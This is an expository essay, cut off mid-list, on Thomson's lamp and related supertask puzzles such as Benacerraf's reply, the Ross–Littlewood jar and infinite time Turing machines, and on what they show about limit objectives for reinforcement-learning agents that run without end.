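# Thomson's lamp and agents that run without end: when limit behaviour and limit objectives are well defined

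## Endless sequences and the agents that produce them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains agents with numerical rewards, often treats an agent as if it ran forever, producing an endless sequence of states, actions and rewards. To judge which of these sequences is better, researchers usually compare limits of some kind, such as the average reward in the long run. Such limits do not always exist, and even when they do, optimizing them can lead to behaviour that is bad at every finite time.

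A supertask, a term coined by Thomson (1954) in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, is an infinite series of steps completed in a finite time. Thomson imagined a reading lamp, at first off, whose button someone presses once in the first minute, once in the next half-minute, once in the quarter-minute after that, and so on, fitting infinitely many presses into two minutes. The puzzle is whether the lamp is on or off when the two minutes are up. Thomson saw a contradiction, but Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers every moment before the two-minute mark and doesn't determine the lamp's state at the mark itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) recounts. An agent that switches something on and off forever goes through the same states as the lamp, but at a steady pace, so it never reaches a point equivalent to the two-minute mark.

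### The loop of action, observation and reward

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) divides the interaction between an agent and its environment into cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward from the environment, and cycle k + 1 begins. The reward is a number that scores how things are going. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect.

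An agent may observe much less than the full state of its environment. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The state describes where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and how messy the lab is at a given moment. If the robot checks for mail in the mailroom, its sensor detects waiting mail 92% of the time, and when there is no mail it wrongly reports some 5% of the time. Anywhere else, the sensor always reports no mail. The robot therefore has to choose its next action based on its history, meaning the actions it has taken and the observations it has received so far.

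A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define both the environment and the agent as functions of the history. The environment maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation, and the agent maps a history to probabilities for the next action. On this view an agent is a policy, regardless of what computes it.

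A policy in this general sense has to cover every possible history. With two actions and two observations, there are 4 histories of one cycle, 16 of two cycles and over a million of ten. A stationary policy is far smaller because it depends only on the current state, so it needs one entry per state.

A policy and an environment together produce a run, which is the whole endless sequence of states, actions and rewards. If either involves chance, the same pair can produce many different runs, so we consider the probability that a run has some property, or the expected reward across runs.

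### Running without a fixed horizon

An agent's horizon is the number of future steps that count in its objective. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks distinguish finite-horizon problems, where the objective covers a fixed number of steps, from infinite-horizon problems, where it covers an endless run. They call a problem indefinite-horizon if it will end, for example when the agent reaches a goal, but the number of steps isn't known in advance.

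If agents run for a fixed number of steps, a designer can compare their total rewards. Over an endless run, the totals may grow without bound. An agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 1 at every other step both have an infinite total, although the first earns twice as fast.

No machine runs forever, but Hutter gives a practical reason to study the infinite case. People often decide how long to keep a system running by watching how well it does, so nobody knows its lifetime in advance. *Towards Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting* calls problems in which the interaction goes on without limit "continuing tasks". Commercial systems come close enough to this for the idealisation to be useful. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a program that predicts programmers' next edits. It handles over 400 million requests a day and keeps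 learning from the responses, with one and a half to two hours between releasing a version and collecting the data for the next. They also describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers to riders, where each match moves a driver and so changes the situation in which the next match is made. Neither service has a scheduled last step, and neither can return to an earlier point in its history and try again.

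An agent that runs without end can still have a finite horizon. Cursor Tab's training objective, for example, scores each suggestion by its immediate reward, so its horizon is a single step even though the requests keep coming. Limits become part of an objective only when it covers the whole run.

### Limits, upper and lower limits, and running averages

A sequence of numbers has a limit L if, for any positive tolerance, all the terms from some point on lie within that tolerance of L. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, … has the limit 1. For a tolerance of 0.01, that point is the seventh term, 127/128, and a smaller tolerance may require a later term. The sequence has no last term, and none of its terms equals 1. Saying that the limit is 1 describes all the terms together and doesn't imply that anything happens after them.

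Many bounded sequences have no limit, but they all have an upper limit, or limsup, and a lower limit, or liminf. The upper limit is defined using the smallest number that no term from the nth onward exceeds. As n grows, terms drop out, so this number never rises, and because the sequence is bounded, it approaches some value, which is the limsup. The liminf is the value approached in the same way by the largest number that no term from the nth onward falls below.

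The textbook chapter *Limit superior, limit inferior, and Bolzano–Weierstrass* works through the sequence 2, 0, 4/3, 0, 6/5, 0, 8/7, 0, …, whose upper limit is 1 and whose lower limit is 0. The upper limit is the largest number that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and here it is smaller than every nonzero term. A bounded sequence always has an upper and a lower limit, and they are equal exactly when the sequence has an ordinary limit.

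The running average offers another way to tame a sequence that jumps about. It replaces the nth term by the mean of the first n terms:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Mathematicians call this running average the Cesàro mean. If the original sequence has a limit, the running average has the same limit. The average can also have a limit when the original sequence has none, which is why they use it.

The running average of a sequence does not always settle. Hutter constructs a sequence from one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. Each new block is long enough to pull the average back, so the average swings forever between values near 1/3 and 2/3, which are its lower and upper limits. Partly for this reason, theorists often define an agent's long-run performance with a lower limit, which exists whether or not the average settles.

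### The toggling agent

The simplest agent with the lamp's pattern has two states, On and Off, and switches between them at every step. It receives a reward of 1 in On and 0 in Off. If it starts in On, its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … without end.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running average | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |

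The rewards do not converge. Their lower limit is 0 and their upper limit is 1, since both values keep recurring. The running average is exactly 1/2 after an even number of steps. After an odd number n of steps it exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2n), because there has been one more On than Off. This excess approaches 0 as n grows, so the running average converges to 1/2.

### Three questions about an endless run

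Asking what an agent does "in the limit" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Does the behaviour itself settle?
2. Does a summary of the behaviour, such as an average, settle?
3. Does the value of the endless run equal the limit of the values of longer and longer finite runs?

The toggling agent's behaviour never settles, because after any step it will return to On and to Off. Its rule never changes, though, and the two are easy to confuse. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's behaviour as converged once the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce its future choices stops falling. By that measure, the toggling agent has converged before its first step, since a rule with a single internal state ("always switch") reproduces everything it will ever do. The measure is useful for telling whether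 an agent has stopped learning, but not whether the lamp stays on.

A run can also settle in one respect but not in another. In one of Boutilier, Dean and Hanks's examples, the office robot only moves counterclockwise through its five locations, so its position cycles forever. Mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, and the robot never picks it up. The chance that the mailbox is still empty after 20 steps is about 1%, and with probability 1 mail eventually arrives and stays in the mailbox.

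The toggling agent's average reward converges to 1/2. Thomson considered the same number for the lamp and dismissed it, because "we attach no sense here to saying that the lamp is half-on". He was right that 1/2 doesn't tell us which state the lamp is in, but it is a meaningful summary of the agent's run, because the agent spends half its time in On.

The answer depends on the summary, though, as Hutter shows with the same alternating rewards. Suppose we compute, at each step, a weighted average of all future rewards, each weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. This average is about 0.526 when the next reward is 1 and about 0.474 when it is 0. It alternates between these two values forever, so it never settles, although the plain running average of the same rewards does.

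An agent's behaviour and the measure of its performance are therefore worth keeping apart even in theory. Abel and colleagues prove that in general environments some agents converge in behaviour, as the paper defines it, before they converge in performance, and that others converge in performance first.

The answer to the remaining question, about values, depends on how runs are scored. If the value of a finite run is its average reward, and the value of an endless run is defined as the limit of those averages, then the limit of the finite runs' values automatically equals the endless run's value. For the toggling agent, both are 1/2. But a designer might instead score a finite run by its final reward. The toggling agent's finite runs then score 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which has no limit, and its endless run has no final reward, so any value for the endless run has to come from an additional rule.

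The finite runs also need not be the opening stretches of one endless run. A designer can work out the best plan for 10 steps, then for 100, then for 1,000, and these plans may differ. Even if they come to resemble some endless plan more and more closely, its value may not be the value that the finite plans were approaching. This can happen even when both the behaviour and the average reward under the endless plan settle completely. Hutter gives a case in which the finite plans earn totals closer and closer to 1, but the endless plan they approach earns nothing.

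## Thomson's argument and Benacerraf's reply

A series of finite plans can approach an endless plan without determining the endless plan's value. The dispute over Thomson's lamp similarly concerns a state that the earlier states don't determine. Thomson believed that the lamp's behaviour before the two-minute mark leads to a contradiction at that mark. Benacerraf (1962), in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, replied that the contradiction depends on a premise Thomson never stated.

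### Why Thomson needed a lamp

Thomson came to the lamp through an argument of Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher who denied that motion is possible. To get from A to B, a traveller must first reach the midpoint, then the midpoint of what remains, and so on, so every journey contains infinitely many others. Zeno concluded that nobody ever completes a journey, because nobody can complete infinitely many. Thomson thought that "completing infinitely many journeys" changes meaning during this argument. A runner who crosses a track has covered infinitely many stretches of it, but only in the sense of having made one run. Thomson set out to show that performing infinitely many separate acts, which is a different feat, is impossible.

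Thomson began with the reasons people had given for thinking it possible to complete infinitely many operations. Bertrand Russell had suggested that someone's skill might improve so fast that each operation took half as long as the one before, so infinitely many operations would take only twice as long as the first. Thomson replied that "an infinity of possible machines is not the possibility of an infinity-machine." For any number n, we can conceive of a machine that writes down the first n whole numbers in 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ minutes, which is about 1.998 minutes for ten numbers. Every such machine finishes within two minutes, but none of them writes down all the numbers.

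This removes an argument for supertasks without giving one against them. The lamp was meant to do that.

### The argument from the lamp

Thomson's argument has six steps:

1. Pressing the button turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on.
2. The lamp is off at the start.
3. Someone presses the button infinitely often in two minutes, at ever-halving intervals.
4. At the end the lamp cannot be on, because the person never turned it on without then turning it off.
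5. It cannot be off, because the person did turn it on, and after that never turned it off without then turning it on again.
6. The lamp must be either on or off.

The last three statements contradict each other, and Thomson blamed the supposition that someone had finished pressing. He anticipated an objection that critics had made to a similar argument by Max Black a few years earlier, which was that it assumed any completed series of acts includes a last act. Thomson agreed that there is no last press, but he was asking about the net result of all the presses, which he thought was a fair question.

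Thomson gave a second example, a machine that writes down every digit of pi in two minutes. If such a machine is possible, then presumably so is another whose dial shows whether the latest digit is odd or even. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 make the dial read 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Thomson asked what the dial shows after the first machine has written all the digits. Unlike the lamp's states, the readings have no regular pattern, but the difficulty is the same, since there is no last digit to determine the final reading.

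His remark about the half-on lamp comes from an attempt to calculate the answer. If on counts as 1 and off as 0, each switching-on adds 1 and each switching-off subtracts 1. The lamp's final state should then be the sum of

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The partial sums are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, like the toggling agent's rewards. They have no limit, but their running average tends to ½, which mathematicians accept as a sum in a wider sense. Since no lamp is half-on, Thomson concluded that we have no agreed way of determining the outcome of a completed supertask.

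That conclusion is weaker than a contradiction. Benacerraf points out that Thomson sometimes called supertasks logically impossible and sometimes said that nobody had explained the concept, without making clear whether he meant these as the same objection.

Thomson did not think a convergent series would help. Suppose a machine adds ½ to 1 in the first minute, ¼ to the result in the next half-minute, and so on. The results are 1½, 1¾, 1⅞, …, with limit 2. Every number the machine computes is below 2, so if it could print only those numbers, it could never print 2. We call 2 the sum of the infinite series because we define the sum as the limit of the partial sums, but that definition doesn't mean the machine reaches 2. Thomson was right to distinguish the limit of a process from its outcome, and Benacerraf used the same distinction against the lamp argument.

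### Aladdin, Bernard and the foul numbers

Benacerraf called the argument neat and convincing, but invalid. He imagined two people, Aladdin and Bernard, who each press the button of a lamp exactly as Thomson describes, starting at time t₀. At t₁, the first moment after all the presses, Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off.

Neither of them has broken an instruction. Each time Aladdin turned his lamp on, he turned it off again before t₁, which is all the instructions require. Thomson's reasons for saying that the lamp can be neither on nor off at t₁ apply only to the moments between t₀ and t₁. Unless the lamp has vanished in what Benacerraf calls "a metaphysical puff of smoke", it must still be on or off at t₁, but the instructions don't determine which.

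Benacerraf showed how odd this reasoning is by applying it to numbers. Suppose that every number below 1 is either fair or foul, and that the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … alternates between the two, starting with foul. The limit of the sequence is 0. By Thomson's reasoning, 0 cannot be foul, because a fair number follows every foul one, and it cannot be fair, because a foul number follows every fair one. Yet 0 must be one or the other, because it is below 1. Nobody would infer that the sequence is impossible. The alternation applies only to members of the sequence, and 0 is not a member, so we can call it fair or foul without contradiction.

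He extended the example to deal with the ½. A fraction below 1 with an odd numerator and denominator 2ⁿ is called foul when n is odd and fair when n is even. The partial sums of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, …, which are alternately foul and fair. They approach 1, which is neither, but it would be silly to conclude that the series cannot exist. In the same way, the partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … give the lamp's state after each press, but we have no reason to expect a sum for the whole series to give its state after all of them.

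The limit of a sequence often lacks properties that all its terms share. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supertasks gives the example of 0.3, 0.33, 0.333, …, where every term is less than 1/3 but the limit is 1/3.

Benacerraf treats the digits of pi similarly. The dial has a rule for each digit it receives but none for what to show after it has received them all. If it were instructed to move on to the digits of √2, it would first show 1, because √2 begins with a 1. Without such an instruction, its reading after the digits of pi is undetermined, like the lamp's state.

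### The missing premise

Thomson's conclusion would follow if the lamp's states before t₁ logically implied its state at t₁. Benacerraf found this premise missing from Thomson's argument. If it were true, the earlier states would have to imply either that the lamp is on at t₁ or that it is off, and they imply neither.

In a dialogue with an imaginary opponent, Benacerraf considers whether Thomson could simply add the premise. This would yield a contradiction, but only between the premise and the supertask, and the premise might be false. The opponent suggests that it is true. Benacerraf answers that its truth is not enough to make the supertask self-contradictory. If a cat has no hat on, "The hat is on the cat" contradicts a true statement, but not itself.

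The premise would not help even if it were obviously true. At most, it would then be obvious that nobody could perform this supertask, which Benacerraf already grants because the lamp's parts would soon wear out. To prove that the supertask is logically impossible, Thomson would need to show that his premise is true purely because of what its words mean. If any true premise were enough, he could just use "No supertask has been performed" as his extra premise.

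So Thomson has to meet a strict standard, but a claim as strong as his requires one. Someone who claimed only that lamps as we know them could never behave like this would have to show much less.

### A step after all the steps

Benacerraf also proposed an explanation of how Thomson came to overlook the gap, based on a distinction between two ways of ordering infinitely many things. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … have a first member and no last one, and mathematicians call this order type ω (omega). Placing one more item after all of them gives a sequence of order type ω + 1, which has a last member but no next-to-last one.

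Thomson used these terms himself. He observed that if someone could recite every whole number in two minutes, they could also recite all of them except 32 and then say "32" as the last step.

The times of the lamp's presses form a sequence of type ω. Adding t₁, which comes after all of them, gives a sequence of type ω + 1. According to Benacerraf, Thomson described a supertask and then asked about the outcome of what Benacerraf jokingly called a "super-duper-task", a supertask with one more task at the end. But nobody has to press anything at t₁. Benacerraf's objection was that Thomson assumed the supertask alone must settle the lamp's state at t₁, not that he believed in an extra press.

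A comparison with running had made this look reasonable. A runner on a track from 0 to 1 passes the points 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Thomson argued that nobody could occupy all of these points without also occupying some point beyond them, such as 1, and that pressing the button infinitely often would be absurd in the same way. Benacerraf replied that the track already contains the point 1 before anyone runs, whereas a series of tasks doesn't come with a further task at its end.

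Benacerraf doubted that logic forces even the runner to reach 1. He described a reluctant genie who shrinks in proportion to the distance left, so that he is half his original height at 1/2 and an eighth of it at 7/8. The genie is told to keep shrinking and to vanish at 1, so he occupies every point before 1 but not 1 itself. The shrinking alone doesn't imply that he vanishes, though. His heights approach zero, but he could still appear at 1 at full size without contradiction. To rule this out, we have to assume that his height doesn't jump. So even when a sequence converges, we need an extra premise to infer the final state from its limit, although that premise is much easier to accept for the genie than for the lamp.

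### What each of them conceded

Benacerraf thought that Thomson had refuted the arguments that supertasks are possible, and that refuting Thomson's own arguments did not show that they are. He suspected that there is no easy proof either way.

Benacerraf even doubted that we could describe circumstances that would justify saying someone had completed a supertask. He compared this to the phrase "thinking robot". He wrote in 1962 that people knew a good deal about thinking and about robots but could not describe anything they would be justified in calling a thinking robot. He insisted that such a failure of imagination is not a contradiction.

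Thomson accepted the criticism. In comments published in 1970 in Wesley Salmon's collection *Zeno's Paradoxes*, he called Benacerraf's paper an "excellent article" that "puts it beyond doubt" that much of his own paper was mistaken.

### A bouncing ball that completes the story

Benacerraf stipulates the different final states of Aladdin's and Bernard's lamps. *Infinite Pains* (1996), by John Earman and John Norton, offered a mechanism that could produce either one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a metal ball bounces on a metal plate, spending one minute in the air after the first bounce, half a minute after the second, a quarter after the third, and so on. After two minutes it has bounced infinitely often and lies still on the plate. The lamp ends on if contact between ball and plate completes its circuit, and off if the lamp is wired so that contact turns it off.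 With either wiring, the lamp goes on and off infinitely often in the two minutes.

In lecture notes on supertasks, Norton derives the timings from a standard idealisation in physics textbooks, in which a ball leaves the plate at a fixed fraction k of the speed at which it arrived. Each bounce then lasts k times as long as the one before. If the first lasts one minute, they all take

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) minutes

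which is two minutes when k is 1/2 and four when k is 3/4. The height of each bounce is k² times the height of the one before, so the heights approach zero. The lamp's state never settles before the end, but the ball's position does, and as long as the ball doesn't jump, it must finish on the plate. The wiring then determines whether the lamp is on.

Norton uses the ball to show that the lamp can consistently end either on or off. If the idealised physics of the ball is consistent, so are both endings. Mathematicians once defended a non-Euclidean geometry in a similar way, by modelling it on the surface of an ordinary sphere, so that any contradiction in it would also be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. Whether a real ball could bounce infinitely often is a separate question about physics.

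The model differs from Thomson's lamp, which stays on or off for a while between presses. The ball touches the plate only for an instant at each bounce, so the lamp is dark apart from momentary flashes with one wiring, and lit apart from momentary gaps with the other. But Thomson's argument requires only that an off follows every on and an on follows every off, and both wirings satisfy that. The two endings don't bring the contradiction back, because they belong to different devices.

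### Must something have switched the lamp on?

A natural objection is that a lamp cannot just happen to be on. If it was off at the start and is on at t₁, something must have switched it on, but no press could have left it on, because the next press reversed each one. The same reasoning seems to rule out the lamp being off.

Norton traces this intuition to a rule that works for every lamp we normally deal with: the latest press before a given time determines the lamp's state at that time. The rule also works for Thomson's lamp at every moment before t₁, since only finitely many presses have happened by then and one of them is the latest. But there is no latest press before t₁, so the rule doesn't assign the lamp a state at t₁. This doesn't imply that the lamp has no state then.

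Thomson's schedule does produce a contradiction if we add a stronger rule, that a lamp is on only if an earlier press turned it on and no press has turned it off since, with a matching condition for off. But this rule adds the missing premise as a law about lamps, and the lamp with the bouncing ball breaks the corresponding law about contacts. When that lamp ends on, every earlier contact has been followed by a break. It is on because the ball is lying on the plate, and no single bounce put it there. Leon (2008), in *Criticism of Benacerraf's criticism of modern eleatics*, grants that the criticism of Thomson is well founded but argues that the laws by which the lamp works still lead to a contradiction. Laws about individual presses can lead to one only if they also determine the lamp's state at a moment with no press immediately before it.

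Pruss (2020), who calls the original lamp a puzzle rather than a paradox, derives a contradiction in a subtler way. The argument assumes that if none of a set of interactions changes a system, removing all of them makes no difference to it, however many there are. Two consecutive presses count as one such interaction, because they leave the lamp as it was. If we pair the first press with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, removing every pair leaves no presses, so the lamp stays off. If we instead pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, removing every pair leaves only the first press, so the lamp ends on. By the assumption, both results must match the original lamp, so it would have to end both on and off.

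*A Step-by-Step Argument for Causal Finitism* (Schmid, 2021) develops the most careful version of this rejoinder. Schmid agrees with Benacerraf that the original story doesn't determine the ending, so he explicitly assumes that the lamp keeps its state unless something changes it, and that only the presses can change it. He defends the principle about removal by arguing that if interactions that each change nothing could together change something, nothing would explain the change. He concludes that nothing can have an infinite causal history, which would rule out the lamp.

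The pairing argument closely resembles a familiar trick with infinite series:

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1

Brackets make no difference in a finite sum, but they do in this infinite series, and mathematicians conclude that the series has no ordinary sum, not that 0 equals 1. The principle about removing pairs of presses also holds for any finite number of pairs, and the dispute is over whether it holds for infinitely many. Schmid's appeal to explanation is a reason to think it does, and may persuade people who dislike unexplained events. But it does not make the principle true by virtue of its meaning, so Benacerraf's objection to the 1954 argument stands.

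Pruss came to doubt the principle too. In the discussion below the post, he imagines taking a sheet of paper out of a cool oven and putting it back the next day. This seems to change nothing, but if his son baked a pie in the meantime, removing the interaction would mean the paper burned. Pruss would restrict the principle to interactions that occupy separate stretches of time. But he was still "worried about this whole approach" because he found it so hard to define an interaction that does nothing.

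Anyone who only wants a definite answer can stipulate one. Schmid notes that if the set-up includes a rule that infinitely many switchings leave the lamp on, its final state no longer depends on how we pair the presses or whether the lamp started on or off.

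## Rules that assign a state after infinitely many steps

A rule that gives Thomson's lamp a final state might be a law of nature, such as the principle that objects don't jump from place to place, or a convention adopted because it is useful. Different rules can give conflicting answers about the same supertask, as in the standard example of a jar of numbered balls.

### Ten balls in, one ball out

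The mathematician John Littlewood published the puzzle in 1953, and ThatsMaths' *The Ross-Littlewood Paradox* (2020) reproduces the passage. At one minute to noon, someone puts balls 1 to 10 into a box and takes out ball 1. At half a minute to noon they put in balls 11 to 20 and take out ball 2, at a quarter of a minute they put in balls 21 to 30 and take out ball 3, and so on. Littlewood asked how many balls are in the box at noon, and answered that there are none. Sheldon Ross later analysed the puzzle in a probability textbook, so philosophers, who usually put the balls in a jar or an urn, call it the Ross–Littlewood paradox.

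Littlewood argued that the jar is empty at noon by tracking each ball. Ball 100, for example, goes in at step 10, comes out at step 100, and is never put back. In general, ball n comes out at step n. Every ball has a number, so every ball has been removed by noon.

Counting the balls leads to the opposite answer. Each step adds nine balls overall, so the jar holds 9n balls after the nth step. If the number of balls at noon is the limit of this sequence, the jar holds infinitely many.

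Both calculations are correct. Let xₖ(n) be 1 if ball k is in the jar after step n, and 0 otherwise. For each k, xₖ(n) is 0 from step k onward, so its limit is 0, and the sum of these limits is 0. But the sum of xₖ(n) over all balls after step n is 9n, which grows without bound. The sum of the limits can differ from the limit of the sums because there are infinitely many balls; with finitely many, the two would be equal.

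Littlewood's argument also depends on which balls are taken out, and the count doesn't record this. Suppose the person takes out ball 10 first, then ball 20, then ball 30. The jar still holds 9, 18, 27, … balls, but only balls numbered with multiples of 10 ever leave. If the person instead takes out balls 4, 5, 6, …, the counts are the same, but only balls 1, 2 and 3 never leave. If the person picks a ball at random at each step, ball 1 stays in the jar at step i with probability 9i/(9i + 1), provided it is still there, and the product of these probabilities tends to 0. The same is true of every other ball, so with probability 1 they all leave eventually.

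### The continuity principle

Benacerraf's point about the lamp also applies to the jar, so even Littlewood's argument needs an extra premise to rule out all the balls reappearing at noon. Koetsier (2012), in *Didactiek met oneindig veel pingpongballen?*, identifies the premise that most people silently assume and calls it the simple continuity principle. Under this principle, if a ball, or a digit written on a ball, takes up a position before noon and keeps it until noon, it still has that position at noon.

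In the 1980s Victor Allis, a student at the Free University in Amsterdam, objected to how readily Ross took the empty jar for granted. In his variant, only balls 1 to 9 go in at the first step. The person then writes a 0 after the 1 on ball 1, making it ball 10, and erases the 0 from the original ball 10 outside the jar, making it ball 1. At the second step balls 11 to 19 go in, ball 2 becomes ball 20, and the ball 20 outside becomes ball 2. After every step the jar contains the same numbers as in Littlewood's version, but no ball ever leaves it.

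By the simple continuity principle, this jar contains infinitely many balls at noon. The digits on the balls also stay in place, so each ball ends up labelled with a whole number followed by infinitely many zeros. For example, the ball that began as 1 became 10 at the first step, 100 at the tenth and 1,000 at the hundredth.

Schmid appeals to explanation here, as he does with the lamp, arguing that two processes that match after every step must end the same way if nothing outside interferes. But the histories of the balls seem to explain the different endings. In Littlewood's version each ball leaves, while in Allis's each ball stays and changes its number. The jars match after every step only if we ignore which ball carries each number.

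In *On some paradoxes of the infinite* (1991), Allis and Koetsier treated such supertasks as movements of objects through space. They argued that a principle of continuity then defines their completion "rather naturally" and without inconsistency. In the general form Koetsier states, an object's position is always a continuous function of time, so a ball that gets closer and closer to some point as noon approaches is at that point at noon.

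The result can still depend on how we model the jar. In a third version, the jar has numbered places, and each ball must lie at the place that matches its current number. Ball 1 moves to place 10, then 100, then 1,000, and at noon no ball is at a numbered place. Whether the jar is empty depends on where these places are. If they converge on a point inside the jar, the general principle puts ball 1 at that point. If they go to infinity, ball 1's positions have no limit, so the principle gives it no final position.

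Koetsier shows that a count can grow without bound and then drop to zero even in an ordinary race. Achilles runs twice as fast as a tortoise, which has a head start, and they reach the finish together at noon. Numbered flags stand along the track. Flag 1 is one unit from the finish, and flag 10n is half as far from it as flag n, so flag 10 is half a unit away and flag 100 a quarter. So whenever the tortoise is at flag 10n, Achilles is at flag n. The flags that the tortoise has reached and Achilles hasn't are then numbers n + 1 to 10n, like the balls in Littlewood's jar. Their number grows without bound before noon, but at noon it is zero because Achilles has caught up.

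### Which quantities are continuous?

The philosopher Jean Paul Van Bendegem objected that the supertask is impossible because the jar would have to be both empty and infinitely full. His conclusion follows only if the number of balls in the jar must be continuous as well as the balls' paths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earman and Norton concluded that either the paths or the number can be continuous, but not both. The race is a good reason to keep the paths continuous, since nobody would deny that Achilles catches the tortoise just to stop the number of flags from jumping.

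Hoek (2021), in *Øystein vs Archimedes*, objects more broadly that supertasks violate the principle that any natural quantity that converges to a value reaches it, as long as nothing else interferes at the last moment. If someone empties a sack of infinitely many apples one by one, infinitely many are left at every time before the end, and none at the end. Hoek concludes that convergence is at best a fallible guide and that philosophers have to consider each supertask on its own terms. He is more sympathetic to continuity of position. A flea that hops 1 inch to the right, ½ inch to the left, ⅓ inch to the right and so on approaches a point about 0.69 inches from its start. Hoek finds it plausible that the flea ends up there, because otherwise it would have to teleport.

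We can sometimes use physics to decide which quantities to treat as continuous. In *On a Puzzle About Sums*, Pérez Laraudogoitia modifies the jar example so that each ball taken from urn A goes into urn B. After step n, A holds 9n balls and B holds n, so both counts grow without bound. If objects move along continuous paths and never appear from nothing or vanish, then every ball is in B at the end and A is empty. Only B's final count equals the limit of its earlier counts. The paper's general criterion is that a physical quantity is continuous at the end of a supertask exactly when the underlying physical theory allows it to be.

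This criterion makes continuity the default wherever the theory doesn't determine the final state, which leads to a disagreement with Hoek. If someone attaches weights of 1, ⅓, ⅕, … kg to a scale, alternating with helium balloons that can lift ½, ¼, ⅙, … kg, the readings approach about 0.69 kg. If two balloons follow each weight instead of one, the readings approach about 0.35 kg. Pérez Laraudogoitia accepts that the final reading depends on the order of attachment. Hoek thinks it must be zero in any order, since the scale ends up with an infinite load and an equal infinite lift. They agree that Littlewood's jar ends up empty, but familiar physics doesn't settle what a scale would read under an infinite load.

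Continuity doesn't determine the final state of the original lamp, because the lamp's states have no limit. The same problem arises for a machine imagined by Max Black, which moves a ball back and forth between two fixed points faster and faster. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that if the ball's path is continuous, the ball cannot be anywhere at the end, because its earlier positions have no limit. Anyone who accepts both that the path is continuous and that matter doesn't vanish has to conclude that the machine is physically impossible.

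### A computer with a rule for infinity

Mathematicians can instead define what happens after infinitely many steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, following a finite program. In 1989, Jeffrey Kidder first defined a version that keeps computing after infinitely many steps, which Hamkins and Lewis (2000) developed in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*.

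The machine's stages are 0, 1, 2, …, followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. At most stages, it works out its next configuration from the one before in the usual way. But no stage comes immediately before ω, so the machine needs a special rule there, which has three parts:

1. The head returns to the first cell of the tape.
2. The machine enters a special "limit" state, so the program can respond to having reached a limit.
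3. Each cell takes the upper limit of its earlier values. If it has settled on 0 or 1 it keeps that value, and if it has alternated forever it becomes 1.

The machine then continues to ω + 1, and applies the rule again at the next limit stage, ω + ω.

Suppose one cell represents Thomson's lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the program keeps switching it. Its values 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an upper limit of 1, so the lamp is on at stage ω. If each cell took the lower limit instead, the lamp would be off. Both rules are consistent, because each gives every cell exactly one value at every limit stage. Hamkins and Lewis chose the upper limit but could have chosen differently, so the lamp's state at ω follows from their convention and not from a fact that Thomson had overlooked.

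*Infinite time Turing machines*, a later introduction by Hamkins, points out that the choice between the upper and lower limit makes no difference to what the machines can compute. The two rules are symmetric. If we swap every 0 and 1 in a cell's history, take the upper limit and swap the result back, we get the lower limit of the original history.

The machine can also reproduce both answers to the jar puzzle. Let cell k of one tape contain 1 while ball k is in the jar and 0 otherwise, and let the program keep a tally on another tape by adding nine 1s at every step of the puzzle. Each cell on the first tape eventually settles on 0, and each tally cell settles on 1. With either the upper-limit or the lower-limit rule, the first tape therefore represents an empty jar at stage ω, while the tally is infinite. The tally matches the number of balls in the jar after every step of the puzzle, but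 not at ω.

### What makes one rule better than another

When a physical law supplies the rule, as it does for the lamp with the bouncing ball, we have a reason independent of anyone's preferences to accept the state it assigns. Without such a law, we can only judge the rule by the purpose we want it to serve.

Hamkins and Lewis wanted a theory of what infinitely long computations could achieve. For example, their machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No ordinary Turing machine can do this. Their machine simulates the program and answers "yes" if the program stops, or "no" if the machine reaches the limit state first.

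The upper-limit rule also lets the machine detect whether something has changed infinitely often. In one algorithm, the machine searches an infinite list for its smallest item in some ordering, keeping a current guess. Whenever it changes its guess, it briefly switches a flag cell from 0 to 1 and back. If the flag is 1 at the limit, the guess changed infinitely often and there is no smallest item. If the flag is 0, the guess settled and is correct. The flag behaves much like Thomson's lamp, and its final 1 is useful because, under this rule, it shows that the flag was switched infinitely often.

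Any unambiguous rule for limit stages would define some kind of machine, but Bournez, Finkel and Girardot (2025), in *Toward higher-order infinite time Turing machines*, asked which rules preserve the properties that make these machines useful. One such property is that a single universal machine can simulate all the others. Four conditions are enough to guarantee this:

- A tape that never changes keeps its contents at the limit.
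- The value of each cell depends only on that cell's own history, by the same rule for every cell.
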